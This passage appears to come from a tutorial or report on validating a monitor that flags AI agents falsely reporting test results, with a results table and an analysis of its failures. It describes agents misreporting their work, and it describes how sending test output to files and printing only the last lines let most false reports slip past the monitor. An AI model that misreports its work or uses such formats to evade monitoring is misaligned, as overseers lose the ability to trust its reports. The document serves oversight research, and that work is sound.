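| Known models, unfamiliar settings | 50 / 950 | 0.97 | 1.5% | 68% | 62% |
| Five customers' fine-tuned versions | 50 / 950 | 0.97 | 2.9% | 78% | 62% |
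| Seventh family | 100 / 1,900 | 0.86 | 1.1% | 32% | 31% |

The random split overstated recall on unseen families by 20 points. The monitor passes the test in unfamiliar settings, where its recall is close to the step 2 prediction.

The monitor narrowly fails on the customers' versions because its FPR is above 2%. Its AUROC is unchanged and its recall at a 1% FPR is about the same as in the rows above, so it needs only a new threshold for fine-tuned models. Even if all five versions had passed, up to 45% of all customers' versions could still have failed.

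The seventh family is a more serious failure. The FPR is fine, so someone who looked only at false alarms would have approved the monitor. Resetting the threshold doesn't improve recall, so the problem is the ranking. The team reads the 68 false reports that the monitor missed and finds that in 53 of them, the agent had sent test output to a file and printed only the last few lines. This family's agents often do this, and it usually keeps the list of failed tests out of the command log. The monitor caught 7 of the 60 false reports from such sessions and 25 of the other 40. It had learned to look for one format of test output, and when the logs contain that format, it works about as well on the seventh family as on the others.

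To fix this without the seventh family's transcripts, the team can have agents from the six training families send their test output to files in several hundred new sessions, keep both the honest and the false reports, and repeat the procedure from step 2. It can then run the new monitor on the seventh family to see whether the repair worked, but this would no longer be a clean test because the team designed the repair around the monitor's mistakes on that family. The next clean test is the new model. Until people have labeled its first 1,000 sessions, the monitor's flags should go to reviewers and not block anything automatically.
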